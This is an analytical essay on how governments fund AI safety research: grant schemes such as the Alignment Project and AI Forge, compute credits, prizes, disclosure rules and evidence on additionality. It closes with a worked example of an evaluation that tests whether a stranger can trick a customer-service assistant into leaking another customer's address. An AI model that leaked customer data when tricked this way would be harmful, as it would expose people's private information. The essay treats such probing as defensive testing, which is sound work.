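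Grants suit this kind of subject because officials don't need to know in advance where the good ideas are. A ministry would have been unlikely to come up with this list of projects by itself. A University of Nottingham project aimed to work out how organisations should investigate AI incidents and learn from them. Another, involving the Health and Safety Executive's research centre, dealt with AI in high-hazard workplaces, and a third dealt with wearable devices with built-in AI.

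Small grants are less suited to research that takes years. Officials described the 20 or so awards in the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* as exploratory and said they would later invite bids for larger projects, so a researcher with a promising first result had to compete again to continue.

In March 2025, the UK government launched the Challenge Fund, a £5 million programme meant to award grants quickly. Under the terms in *Grants*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), universities and non-profits could apply for £50,000 to £200,000 to study problems such as cyber-attacks and the misuse of AI. AISI planned to shortlist applications within two to four weeks, allow about two weeks for a full proposal and decide within another four. Applications closed on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's tender website. AISI asked for research that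 would not happen without its money, but it is hard for reviewers to check an applicant's promise that this is the case.

### A fund shared with companies and charities

AISI's Alignment Project is much larger than either of those schemes, partly because other organisations help to pay for it. It funds alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. The fund opened with £15 million on 30 July 2025, according to *The Alignment Project*, a notice on the UK government's grants website. It had grown to £27 million by 20 February 2026, when ministers announced the first awards.

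OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of that total. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no figure for any other individual contribution. Two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), also support the project, as do the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The coalition also includes Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, and philanthropic funders and investors such as Schmidt Sciences and Sympatico Ventures.

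The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries, so fewer than one application in thirteen succeeded. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, which puts the total awarded at over £27 million. That works out to an average of around £450,000 per project.

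The winners include people who had done little work on AI safety before. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour. Their project is partly about whether making an AI system forget could help people control it. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning.

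At the AI Security Institute, staff called "research sponsors" judged first-stage applications on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, according to the institute's *How to apply*. The sponsors then spent about four weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its proposal before a separate panel assessed it. Keeping the sponsors off that panel was sensible because they had helped to write the proposals. But each funder could also score applications by its own criteria.

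The Alignment Project therefore works more like a shared application process for several funders than a single fund. For example, CIFAR's research programme under the Canadian AI Safety Institute funded four of the projects, two of them at the Alberta research institute Amii. Amii (2026) reports that each of its two projects will receive $165,000 (presumably Canadian) for a year, with an option to extend for another. One tests a way of correcting unwanted behaviour that a model develops after release. The other uses statistical tools from fields that study rare events to estimate the frequency of model failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch.

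Joint funding by governments and private funders saves researchers from applying to each funder separately, and gives smaller countries access to reviewers they might struggle to recruit. But successful applicants may work under different rules, because universities and charities usually get grants, while a company may get an investment in exchange for shares. Public and private funders might also want different research, so if companies provide much of the money, they could gain some influence over which research is funded.

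Governments can put in their own money first and invite industry to add more. Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research started this way, with £8.22 million of public funding, as Sims reported in *Security Matters*. This lets officials set the research agenda before companies join, but they can't know how much private money will follow.

### Late payments and short contracts

Grant terms affect who can afford to take part. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the fund covers all eligible costs but normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on its progress. An average year-long project would spend about £37,500 a month. If each payment arrived four weeks after the month ended, the host organisation would need about £75,000 of its own money to cover the gap. A large university could do this easily, but a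 new non-profit might not have the money. The institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

Hiring is another problem. AISI expects most projects to last between six months and two years, with one year as the default, and wants them to start within about two weeks of signing. Applicants pointed out that nobody can recruit a researcher in two weeks. AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment time into their plans. It will pay PhD students while they work on a project, but not for a whole four-year doctorate. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the funding agreement ends.

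These terms would matter less if researchers could count on another round. In February 2026, the government said a second round would open that summer, and the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* also gave summer 2026 as the expected date. By mid-August, the institute was telling applicants that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to run other academic grant schemes.

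*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, which HM Treasury published on 24 October 2026, includes an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI). HM Treasury says the money is for research, technical standards and testing new AI systems, and gives no date for another round of alignment grants. AISI can probably afford more grants, but researchers can't yet plan around them.

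AISI may have had good reasons to wait. Its first 60 projects had barely started by the summer, so reviewers in a second round would have known little about what they had achieved. But announcing a date for that round and then dropping it did harm. Some researchers will have held back a proposal for the summer instead of sending it to another funder. The 41 shortlisted teams that were not funded had already worked with AISI's staff on full proposals, which they could have revised and resubmitted.

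If each first-stage application took three working days and each full proposal took fifteen, applicants spent about 3,900 days on the round, or roughly 18 years of one person's working time. Those durations are guesses, but even half that total would be a lot of time to waste.

Short grants also hurt successful teams. Suppose a team with a one-year grant takes four months to hire a researcher. If no follow-on grant is expected, the researcher will probably spend the last three of the remaining eight months looking for another job, so the project gets about five months of their full attention. An AI company is an obvious next employer, and if the researcher stops publishing there, the public loses much of the expertise it paid to develop.

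Canada's option of a second year partly makes up for short grants at little cost, because a team that does well can continue without entering another competition. Longer grants would help more but would fund fewer teams. If the same £27 million had paid for two years of each project instead of one, it would have supported about 30 projects rather than 60. Funding 60 short projects may be a reasonable start in a young field where nobody knows which ideas will work, provided the best ones can continue.

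### Directed research programmes

Some research is useful only if several teams build compatible parts. For this kind of research, it makes more sense for the funder to set the goal and commission the work than to award many separate grants, which can produce good papers that don't fit together.

ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, funds a programme called Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme has £59 million, more than twice as much as the Alignment Project. It aims to show that AI agents can model and verify critical systems, such as those that control physical equipment. ARIA wants mathematical guarantees that a system will behave safely in every case within a stated description of the world, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases someone tried.

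Such a guarantee has several parts. Take software that opens and closes valves in a gas network:

1. Engineers write a world model, a mathematical description of the pipes, the valves and the ways in which demand can vary.
2. They write a specification of what must always hold, for example that the pressure never exceeds a certain limit.
3. A person or an AI system designs the controller, the software that operates the valves.
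4. The designer also supplies a proof certificate, an argument that the controller meets the specification in that world model. A computer can check the certificate quickly, even if finding it was very hard.

A valid certificate covers only the pipes included in the world model. If the engineers forgot a corroded section, the network could burst even with a valid proof. The method shifts much of the work from testing the controller to describing the world correctly.

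All four steps need a common mathematical language, so ARIA could not simply fund the best individual proposals. It asked its university and independent theory teams to contribute to a single, roughly dissertation-length document that defines the languages. Other teams work on the software platform, how people and institutions would use it, and applications. Trout expects companies to underfund this kind of work.

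A directed programme's weakness is that many projects depend on one bet. If the world models prove too hard to write, an excellent common language for them will be of limited use. ARIA can respond by ending some projects and starting others. It lists several of the theory projects as closed, though they may simply have finished, and it is taking applications for a cybersecurity track.

AI Forge, an American programme launched in 2026, combines direction with competition. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, founded it and work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing and standards body. Officials and AI companies agreed on 15 research challenges in three areas: understanding why AI systems behave as they do, keeping them under human control and making them resist deliberate attack. The NSF says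 many of the problems most important for national security get too little attention because they have no immediate commercial use, which is close to Nelson's argument for funding basic research.

Universities then compete to work on the challenges. According to the AI Forge forum's website, each may enter one proposal per round, and the selected teams get twelve months and, in the first round, up to $1.5 million. An outside organisation, Riverside Research, runs the process, and a governing council hears pitches from the shortlisted teams and picks the winners. Only American universities and military academies can take part, and the lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident.

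The initial call drew nearly 130 responses, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*, but the forum still listed no active projects in August 2026. The agencies plan to revise the challenges every six months and invite new proposals about as often. Regular calls are easier to plan around than an occasional large round. Frequent revisions also make it less likely that everyone keeps working on an outdated problem, though the challenges could change twice before a twelve-month project ends.

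### Research inside government

A government can also hire researchers. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and priority access to leading models. The extra £120 million from October 2026 is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's fund, although the two sums may cover different periods. It is part of a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*).

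An institute is the natural choice for testing unreleased models, because developers will not give them to hundreds of university teams and some tests draw on secret information about weapons or cyber-attacks. An institute's permanent staff can also maintain tools for longer than a one-year grant would allow, as AISI does with its free testing software, Inspect.

AISI's independence is more limited. Ministers can change its priorities, and its staff depend on developers for early access to models, which may make them reluctant to embarrass those companies. Civil servants also need permission to publish unwelcome results, while university researchers can usually publish them without it. An institute is therefore a poor substitute for outside grants, even when it costs less per researcher. AISI does its own research, funds outside grants, and lends staff to advise grant holders, which seems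 better than either an institute or grants alone.

### Computing credits

Safety research often needs a lot of computing power. Running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests once cost about $40,000, more than half of the smallest Alignment Project grant. Many funders therefore offer credits that researchers can spend on cloud computing or on access to a company's models.

The Alignment Project has a computing budget with Amazon Web Services and other providers, and the AI Security Institute lets applicants ask for dedicated hardware if their work needs extra security. AI Forge asks teams to estimate their computing separately from their main budget and sets no fixed computing limit for each project, so a team with an expensive experiment doesn't have to hire fewer people to pay for it. Computing credits also avoid the problem of payment in arrears, since researchers can use them without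 first spending their own money.

Model credits can be worth less than their stated value. OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in credits to a new British laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to HM Treasury. The government is contributing £100 million in cash. The companies' contribution is probably worth less than twice the government's, because a credit costs a company only what it spends on running the model. If that were 40p for each £1 of credit, the full £200 million would cost the companies £80 million. The laboratory can't pay salaries with credits, and they are worth £200 million to it only if its scientists would have bought that much access at full price.

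Credits also affect what researchers can study. Someone with paid access to a model can send it questions and record the answers, which is enough for many evaluations. Studying how the model works inside requires its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and companies rarely release those for their best models. Credits from one company may also draw researchers towards that company's models. Public money that researchers could spend with any supplier would avoid this but cost taxpayers more.

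### Prizes and purchase commitments

With a prize, the government describes the result it wants and pays whoever achieves it. A purchase commitment is similar, except that the government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, as donors have done to encourage vaccine development. AISI's Challenge Fund pays for research whether or not the research succeeds, so it isn't a prize despite its name.

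Both methods could suit the £500,000 test suite that no single appliance seller would pay to write. The government could promise £600,000 to the first team that produces a suite meeting a published standard and releases it for anyone to use. It wouldn't need to pick a team in advance, and the taxpayer would lose very little if nobody succeeded.

A government offering a prize would have to write the standard for winning it, which is hard because even a well-known test can have serious faults, as the original airline test did. A team competing for the prize has a strong incentive to meet only the letter of the standard. The government would need skilled testers to check the entries, and hiring them might cost nearly as much as paying the team directly.

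Prizes also push the risk onto the researchers. If five equally good teams each have to spend £200,000 to compete, each can expect a one-in-five chance of winning, so the prize must be more than £1 million to make entering worthwhile. Together they spend £1 million to produce one winning entry, which may be worthwhile if they try very different ideas, but less so if they all write much the same software. A university group without £200,000 to spare could not enter. Prizes are particularly unsuitable for exploratory research, because nobody can yet describe what success would look like.

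### What "open" requires

Publicly funded research isn't automatically open. If a paper describes a new test but leaves out the code, another team may need months to recreate the code. If the code is online without a licence, a company that copies it may be breaking the law.

At a minimum, open research needs a licence that lets others use, change and share the work, including in commercial products. The code should come with the prompts, settings and scaffold the researchers used. Other teams need the test questions and detailed results so they can check the findings without paying to run everything again. If real data from customers or patients has to stay private, researchers can sometimes publish artificial examples of the same kind.

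AI Forge encourages teams to use Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use and sell the code and covers the contributors' relevant patents. Teams may use an equally permissive licence if the government approves. They must also declare any software or inventions they already owned, because otherwise a team could release an open tool that works only with a component that others have to buy.

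Recipients of Alignment Project funding own what they develop and give the project a free, worldwide licence to use it, which the project can pass on to others. An appliance seller would still need permission from the researchers or the project to use a new test. Limits on publication depend on the funder and the type of project, and the AI Security Institute warns that commercial concerns may matter more where investors provide the money. Many academics will publish everything anyway because their careers depend on it, but start-ups are less likely to.

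The Alignment Project, a pooled international fund, has looser rules on openness than a programme for American national security. This may be because it has to satisfy many funders, some of which invest in companies for profit. Its public funders could still require open release for the projects they pay for themselves. Requiring a more permissive licence would cost them nothing directly, although it might deter some companies from applying.

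### What researchers should keep back

Some results would help attackers more than anyone else. For example, a grant holder might discover a phrase that makes many customer-service assistants reveal other people's addresses. Publishing it at once would put customers at risk, but if it stayed secret forever, firms couldn't check their own assistants for the fault. Security researchers usually tell the affected companies first and publish after those companies have had time to fix the problem. The same approach would work here.

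Delaying publication doesn't help when nobody can fix the problem. Questions that test whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon could guide someone who wants to make one. Researchers can publish the method and scores but share the questions only with testers they trust. Keeping even harmless questions private also stops developers from training models on the answers.

The decision to withhold a finding should depend on what an attacker would gain from it. Withholding a technique that is already on public forums mostly inconveniences defenders. A funder should also agree on the rules before the research starts and give the final decision to someone with no stake in the result, because the risk of helping attackers is a convenient excuse for burying a finding that embarrasses a company or government. The Alignment Project settles limits case by case, which is flexible, but researchers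 may not know what they can publish until they have a result.

### Which research to pay for first

Funders also need some idea of which subjects to fund. For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Only 53 took part, and they rated about five areas each on average. About half were academics, and only one worked mainly for a government.

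The respondents rated two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25.

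| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
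| Testing for cyber-attack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The exact order means little because only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it the maximum. If one of them had answered "neutral", its score would have fallen to about 18.4, moving it from first place to sixth. The high ratings for monitoring agents and finding hidden abilities are more reliable because they come from nine and sixteen people, respectively.

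Respondents generally favoured practical tests and monitoring, and ranked traditional machine-learning theory near the bottom. They rated some security work as very important but too big for $10 million over two years. Controlling access to AI systems, for instance, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues recommend small, quick funding for independent tests and monitoring tools, and larger coordinated programmes for security. Grants would suit the tests and tools, while security work seems better suited to a directed programme.

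At $1.30 to the pound, $10 million would pay for about 17 Alignment Project grants of average size. The survey therefore offers some evidence about what a modest programme could achieve, but not about whether a single grant would make a difference.

The survey's results also partly conflict with what governments have funded. One Alignment Project grant went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who hope to make the outcome of training easier to predict by studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Optimisation theory was among the survey's lowest-rated subjects. That doesn't make the grant a mistake, because the two-year test counts against research that pays off slowly, which is where companies are most likely to underinvest. A government that followed the ranking closely could end up paying for tests that developers already have some reason to run.

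Respondents may also have favoured their own subjects. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written papers on the areas in question and asked them to rate only the areas they knew well. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody can check how much this affected the results. The possible bias also makes it less impressive that 52 of the 53 respondents named at least one area as both important and tractable.

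The survey closed in March 2025, before AI agents became as capable and common as they are now. Monitoring them has probably become more urgent since then, and $10 million may buy more or less progress than respondents expected. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a version that experts would update continuously. This would be far more useful than a single ranking to a funder that chooses projects every six or twelve months, and it would cost very little compared with the grants.

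## Whether public money adds research or replaces other funding

A government can fund excellent research through a fair competition and still change very little if the researchers would have found the money elsewhere. Economists use the term "additionality" for research that would not have happened without public money. "Crowding out" is a fall in private spending because public money now pays for the same thing.

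Suppose a government gives ten research teams £500,000 each. Without the grants, a charity would have funded three of the projects and an AI developer would have paid for one. The government has spent £5 million, but only six of the ten projects would have gone unfunded without it. If the charity spends the £1.5 million it saved on three other safety projects, the field gains nine projects in total, but if it gives the money to a hospital, the field gains six. The amount of research that public money adds therefore depends partly on what other funders do with the money they save, which the government can't learn from its own records.

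### Comparing winners with near misses

A fair way to measure a grant's effect is to compare applicants who scored just above the funding cut-off with those who scored just below it, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. If the lowest-scoring winner got 71 and the highest-scoring rejected applicant got 70, the two are probably much alike apart from the grant. Across many such pairs, any later difference is likely to be due to the grant. Comparing all funded researchers with all unfunded ones is misleading because reviewers pick the strongest applicants, who would probably have done better anyway.

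*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) used this method to study US Department of Energy grants to small technology firms. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, and a separate office then set the number. The average competition had about ten applicants and fewer than two winners. The data covered 7,436 firms from 1983 to 2013, with rankings from 1995 onwards.

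Howell found no crowding out on average. A first grant of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning revenue from 52% to 63%. The effects were largest for young firms, which seem to have used the money to show investors that their technology worked. The officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed, so the firms that narrowly missed a grant are a fair comparison for those that received one.

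Larger follow-up grants of $1 million had little or no measurable effect. Howell reports in a later summary of this research, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, that almost 40% of first-stage winners did not apply for the second stage, and that these were disproportionately firms that had found investors. Grants also seemed to crowd out private investment among larger firms that won many of them.

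For AI safety, these results favour small grants to new teams over repeated grants to established ones. They are weaker evidence against funding a successful team for a second year, because an energy firm with a working prototype can go to investors, but a university team that gives its results away usually has nothing to sell them. Howell also cautions that the study does not directly address the value of research as a public good.

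### Research that other people use

Medical research is a closer match for open safety research because its results are public and companies build on them. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and company patents between 1980 and 2012. Each NIH institute funds applications in order of their scores until its budget runs out. In some years, more of a research area's borderline applications happened to fall just above the cutoff than just below it, so the area received extra money for reasons unrelated to its promise.

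Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two to three grants. They counted all company patents in related areas, including those that did not build on NIH research, so the figure accounts for any private research that public money displaced. Half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the original grant addressed, which is consistent with Nelson's argument about basic research.

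Studies of single programmes can miss effects on the rest of the economy. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) instead examines major changes in the research budgets of five US agencies since the Second World War, excluding changes that might have been responses to economic conditions. When increases in civilian research budgets raised the government's stock of research by 1%, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate returns of 140% to 210%, considerably higher than comparable estimates for public infrastructure. Private research spending also rose slightly rather than being crowded out.

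Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence of a lasting productivity gain from military research. Secrecy may be one reason, since companies can't build on results they never see. But military research also goes more towards developing products, and its benefits may take longer to appear.

Who pays for research can affect how open it is, even when the total amount of research stays the same. According to NBER's summary of a study by Babina, Howell and colleagues, when federal funding fell, researchers at 22 American universities published less, especially basic research, and their chance of being named as an inventor on a patent doubled. Private funders had partly replaced the government, and their contracts gave them more control over the results. A public grant that replaces an equal amount of company money could therefore still add open research, even though total spending would not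 change.

### Why these results may not carry over

All these studies measure success by patents, revenue or productivity. A good safety method may never produce a patent, and its benefit may be preventing an accident. It also has no effect until developers adopt it, and they may have little reason to adopt a method that makes their product slower. A drug company, by contrast, has a clear commercial reason to use a public discovery about cancer.

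The productivity gains that Fieldhouse and Mertens found became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Many people in AI safety expect AI to transform the economy much sooner, and a method designed for one generation of models may not work on the next. The historical returns could still apply to mathematics or to training researchers, but they are a poor guide to what a one-year grant for testing today's models will achieve.

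Safety researchers also need some things that money can't buy. AI companies decide who gets access to the inner workings of the best models, so two safety teams with the same budget may have very different access, whereas medical laboratories with the same budget can usually buy the same equipment. If neither a team that wins a grant nor one that narrowly misses out has access, the grant may make little difference to what either can study.

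The supply of researchers may be the biggest difference. Technical AI safety had perhaps 600 full-time researchers in 2025, so a few large grants can change the field's whole job market. The NIH can spend another $10 million without noticeably changing the demand for biologists.

### What other funders pay for

Philanthropy has grown so quickly that any 2024 estimate of how much research public money adds is out of date. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, an American organisation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about ten times the Alignment Project's whole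 fund.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a non-profit founded in June 2026 and led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million of base funding and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. At $1.30 to the pound, the grant is worth about £123 million, slightly more than AISI's extra £120 million.

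A government that offers £200,000 to a team with a good chance of philanthropic funding probably adds little. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, which predicts what donations will achieve, makes the similar point that large institutional grants to researchers dilute the effect of small ones. More philanthropic money may be coming. Resolution expects donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public.

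But Coefficient Giving still expects to reject good proposals, and says its staff's time is the main limit on its work. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it also concedes that it was slow to recognise how advances in AI were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and that another fund had moved earlier. Coefficient Giving provides so much of the field's money that work it overlooks may go unfunded. Public funders that use different reviewers could support that work.

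Public money may even attract private money. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from any one source, so that a dollar from someone else can unlock roughly a dollar from its main donor. Under such a rule, a £500,000 public grant would bring an organisation about £1 million. The extra half would be new money for that organisation, though perhaps not for the field, since the donor might otherwise have given it to another safety group. Nor does every grantee follow the rule: Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far. (Coefficient Giving wrote the article to recruit donors, so it had a reason to stress the benefits of their money.)

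Companies give much less to outside researchers, and usually for narrower purposes. In August 2026, the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 per project in credits for Tinker, its model-training service. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) asks for research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Suggested topics include safeguards that survive further training and ways to teach a model to defend computer systems without making it better at attacking them. These topics are useful, and they also matter to the company, which had just released two open-weight models. A public grant for salaries would complement the credits.

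A joint call announced in June 2026 offers up to $10 million for research on how large numbers of AI agents behave together. The funders are Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British public agency ARIA, with support from Google's charitable arm. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) asks for simulated marketplaces, methods for detecting dangerous group behaviour and tests of the systems agents use to identify one another. Awards go up to $300,000 or $1 million depending on the tier, according to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*. ARIA's participation may have persuaded the other funders to give more, or it may have replaced money they would otherwise have given. Nobody can tell which without knowing what they would have given without ARIA.

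The same uncertainty applies to the £5.6 million that OpenAI gave to the Alignment Project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the gift as support for ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading companies. AISI had already launched the fund and recruited reviewers, which made it easy for OpenAI to contribute. Public money seems to have attracted private money here, unless OpenAI would have given the same amount to outside researchers in another way.

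### Higher pay or more researchers

Even when public money increases total spending on safety, it may not increase the amount of research as much. If the number of qualified people is fixed, a new funder can hire only by outbidding someone else.

The important quantity is the elasticity of supply, *e*: the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when their pay rises by 1%. If all the money goes on pay, then for a small increase in funding the share that buys additional researchers is

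*e* / (1 + *e*)

and the rest goes on higher pay for everyone. Suppose 600 researchers cost £150,000 each, or £90 million in total, and a government adds £9 million a year while other funders keep spending the same.

| Elasticity of supply | Rise in pay | Additional researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6.6% | 19 |
| 1 | 4.9% | 29 |
| 3 | 2.4% | 44 |

With an elasticity of 1, the government's £9 million pays for 57 researchers. But because pay has risen, the other funders' £90 million pays for 572 people instead of 600. The field therefore gains only 29 people, although the government could truthfully report 57 new posts.

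Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found evidence of this effect in American wage data. Most research spending is on salaries, and government funding significantly raised the pay of scientists, particularly physicists and aeronautical engineers. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of what research funding achieves could be 30% to 50% too high. If so, the true effect is still about two-thirds to three-quarters of the usual estimate.

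Events in 2026 suggest intense competition for experienced safety researchers. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries, and says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Resolution pays well above what non-profits and universities normally offer, and aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. According to FutureSearch, Resolution's founders came from the alignment team at AISI, the British government's institute, and from Timaeus, a smaller non-profit. In this case philanthropy outbid a public institute, and a government that tried to hire the same people back would mostly be paying more for research they were already doing.

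However, pay rises can be more useful than they look. In *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?*, Howell and Brown compared small firms near the cut-off for research grants and found that winners hired more people and paid their existing staff more, especially those who had been there longest. Howell explains the raises by suggesting that employees of struggling firms accept low pay early on in return for more later. A safety non-profit that underpays its staff for two years may also need a grant to keep them.

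The opposing claim is that government grants bring in people from other disciplines. AISI designed the Alignment Project to do this, and its call for applications explicitly welcomed people who had never considered alignment. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT, who aren't existing safety researchers on higher salaries. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that, over longer periods, bigger civilian research budgets increased the number of researchers and of doctorates in science and engineering.

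Persuading established scientists to change subject can be very expensive, though. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) studied NIH competitions that set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours. Myers compared each scientist's earlier papers with the topics on offer, looked at who applied, and estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change the direction of their research by 30%, a shift that is common in the data. Winners did move towards the chosen topic, but the effect faded after four to five years.

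The largest Alignment Project grant was £1 million, or about $1.3 million. On the estimate in *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), that should attract few researchers from other fields, yet more than 800 teams applied. Many probably didn't have to change their work much. A mathematician can apply familiar methods to a new problem without rebuilding a laboratory, and AI was already attracting researchers' attention. The applicants were also the people who found switching easiest, so their number is weak evidence of how much it would cost to attract everyone else. Myers adds that targeted grants may draw in more productive scientists, whose extra output could more than cover the cost of the switch.

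Senior outsiders may be particularly valuable because the field already has many beginners. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, the evaluation specialist Thomas-Walters (2026) cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Żurek's review found a shortage of experienced people to supervise them. A professor from another field has to learn the subject but already knows how to run a research group. Coefficient Giving is also trying to attract senior outsiders, with $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety.

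Both claims are therefore probably right, but about different grants. Money for well-known safety specialists mostly goes into a bidding war that governments are badly placed to win, while money for outsiders is more likely to bring new people into the field. AI could also ease the shortage of researchers. Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI systems that do part of the theoretical research, and if this works, funders will be able to fund more research with fewer new hires.

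### The missing evaluation

No AI safety grant programme appears to have published a comparison between the researchers it funded and similar applicants it rejected. The closest evidence comes from fellowships and courses that train people for the field. Thomas-Walters examined 17 of them and found that none had published results for a comparison group or followed up rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

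MATS, a large research fellowship, is among the more open programmes. Its co-director, Ryan Kidd, replied that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But only 46% of former participants answered the alumni survey that Thomas-Walters examined, and 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Those alumni might well have entered the field anyway. According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail but has not published the results.

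Thomas-Walters also points out that a fellowship can change one person's career without adding to the field. If a graduate gets a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken, the employer is no better off. Researchers can use a near-miss study to find out whether the fellowship changed what an applicant did, but they need to survey employers to find out whether someone else lost the job.

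AISI could run a near-miss study of the Alignment Project without holding another competition. It has scores for all the shortlisted proposals, including the 41 it turned down. Researchers could check whether the rejected teams found other money, did the project anyway, or were still working on alignment two or three years later. They could find much of this in publications and on professional websites. AISI might need the applicants' consent to use their scores. Its staff also helped all the shortlisted teams, which could have changed the rejected teams' plans too.

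The sample would be small. Suppose AISI compared the 20 winners and 20 losers nearest the cut-off, and found 80% of the winners and 50% of the losers still working on alignment. The difference is 30 percentage points, but with so few teams, the 95% margin of error is about 28 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 60 points. Several funders would have to pool their results to get a useful estimate.

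Funders can also record their expectations in advance. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* considers what each of 18 AI safety proposals open in July 2026 would achieve with no donation, part of the money or all of it. Applicants and reviewers could make the same three predictions for a public grant. The predictions for unfunded projects would be especially valuable because a funder could later check them against what the rejected teams did.

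## Publicly funded software for testing AI systems

Governments also pay for software that other organisations can use to test AI. In May 2024, AISI released Inspect, a free framework for building and running evaluations. It contains the parts that most tests have in common, so a team only has to write what is specific to its own test. AISI's licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software.

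It is hard to know what the winner of a research grant would have done without it. The evidence on Inspect is slightly better, because two prominent users, Apollo Research and METR, had built their own frameworks before switching to it. Both test advanced AI models, and neither is part of a government.

### A test for the appliance seller

Suppose the appliance seller wants to know whether a stranger can trick its assistant into revealing another customer's address. The framework's documentation, AISI's *Inspect*, divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. This test also needs a sandbox, because the assistant can look up orders. The firm would go through these steps:

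1. Write the dataset, a table of test cases. One column holds 200 messages that a stranger might send, such as a request to confirm the delivery address for someone else's order. The other holds the address that the assistant must not reveal.
2. Choose a solver, the procedure that produces an answer to each message. The simplest one sends the message to the model once. The seller needs one that behaves like the real assistant, with the firm's standing instructions and the ability to look up an order before replying.
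3. Set up a sandbox, an isolated environment where the assistant's actions can't affect anything real. The seller gives it a copy of the order system that contains only invented customers.
4. Choose a scorer, which marks the answers. It could search each reply for the forbidden address and record a leak if it finds one.
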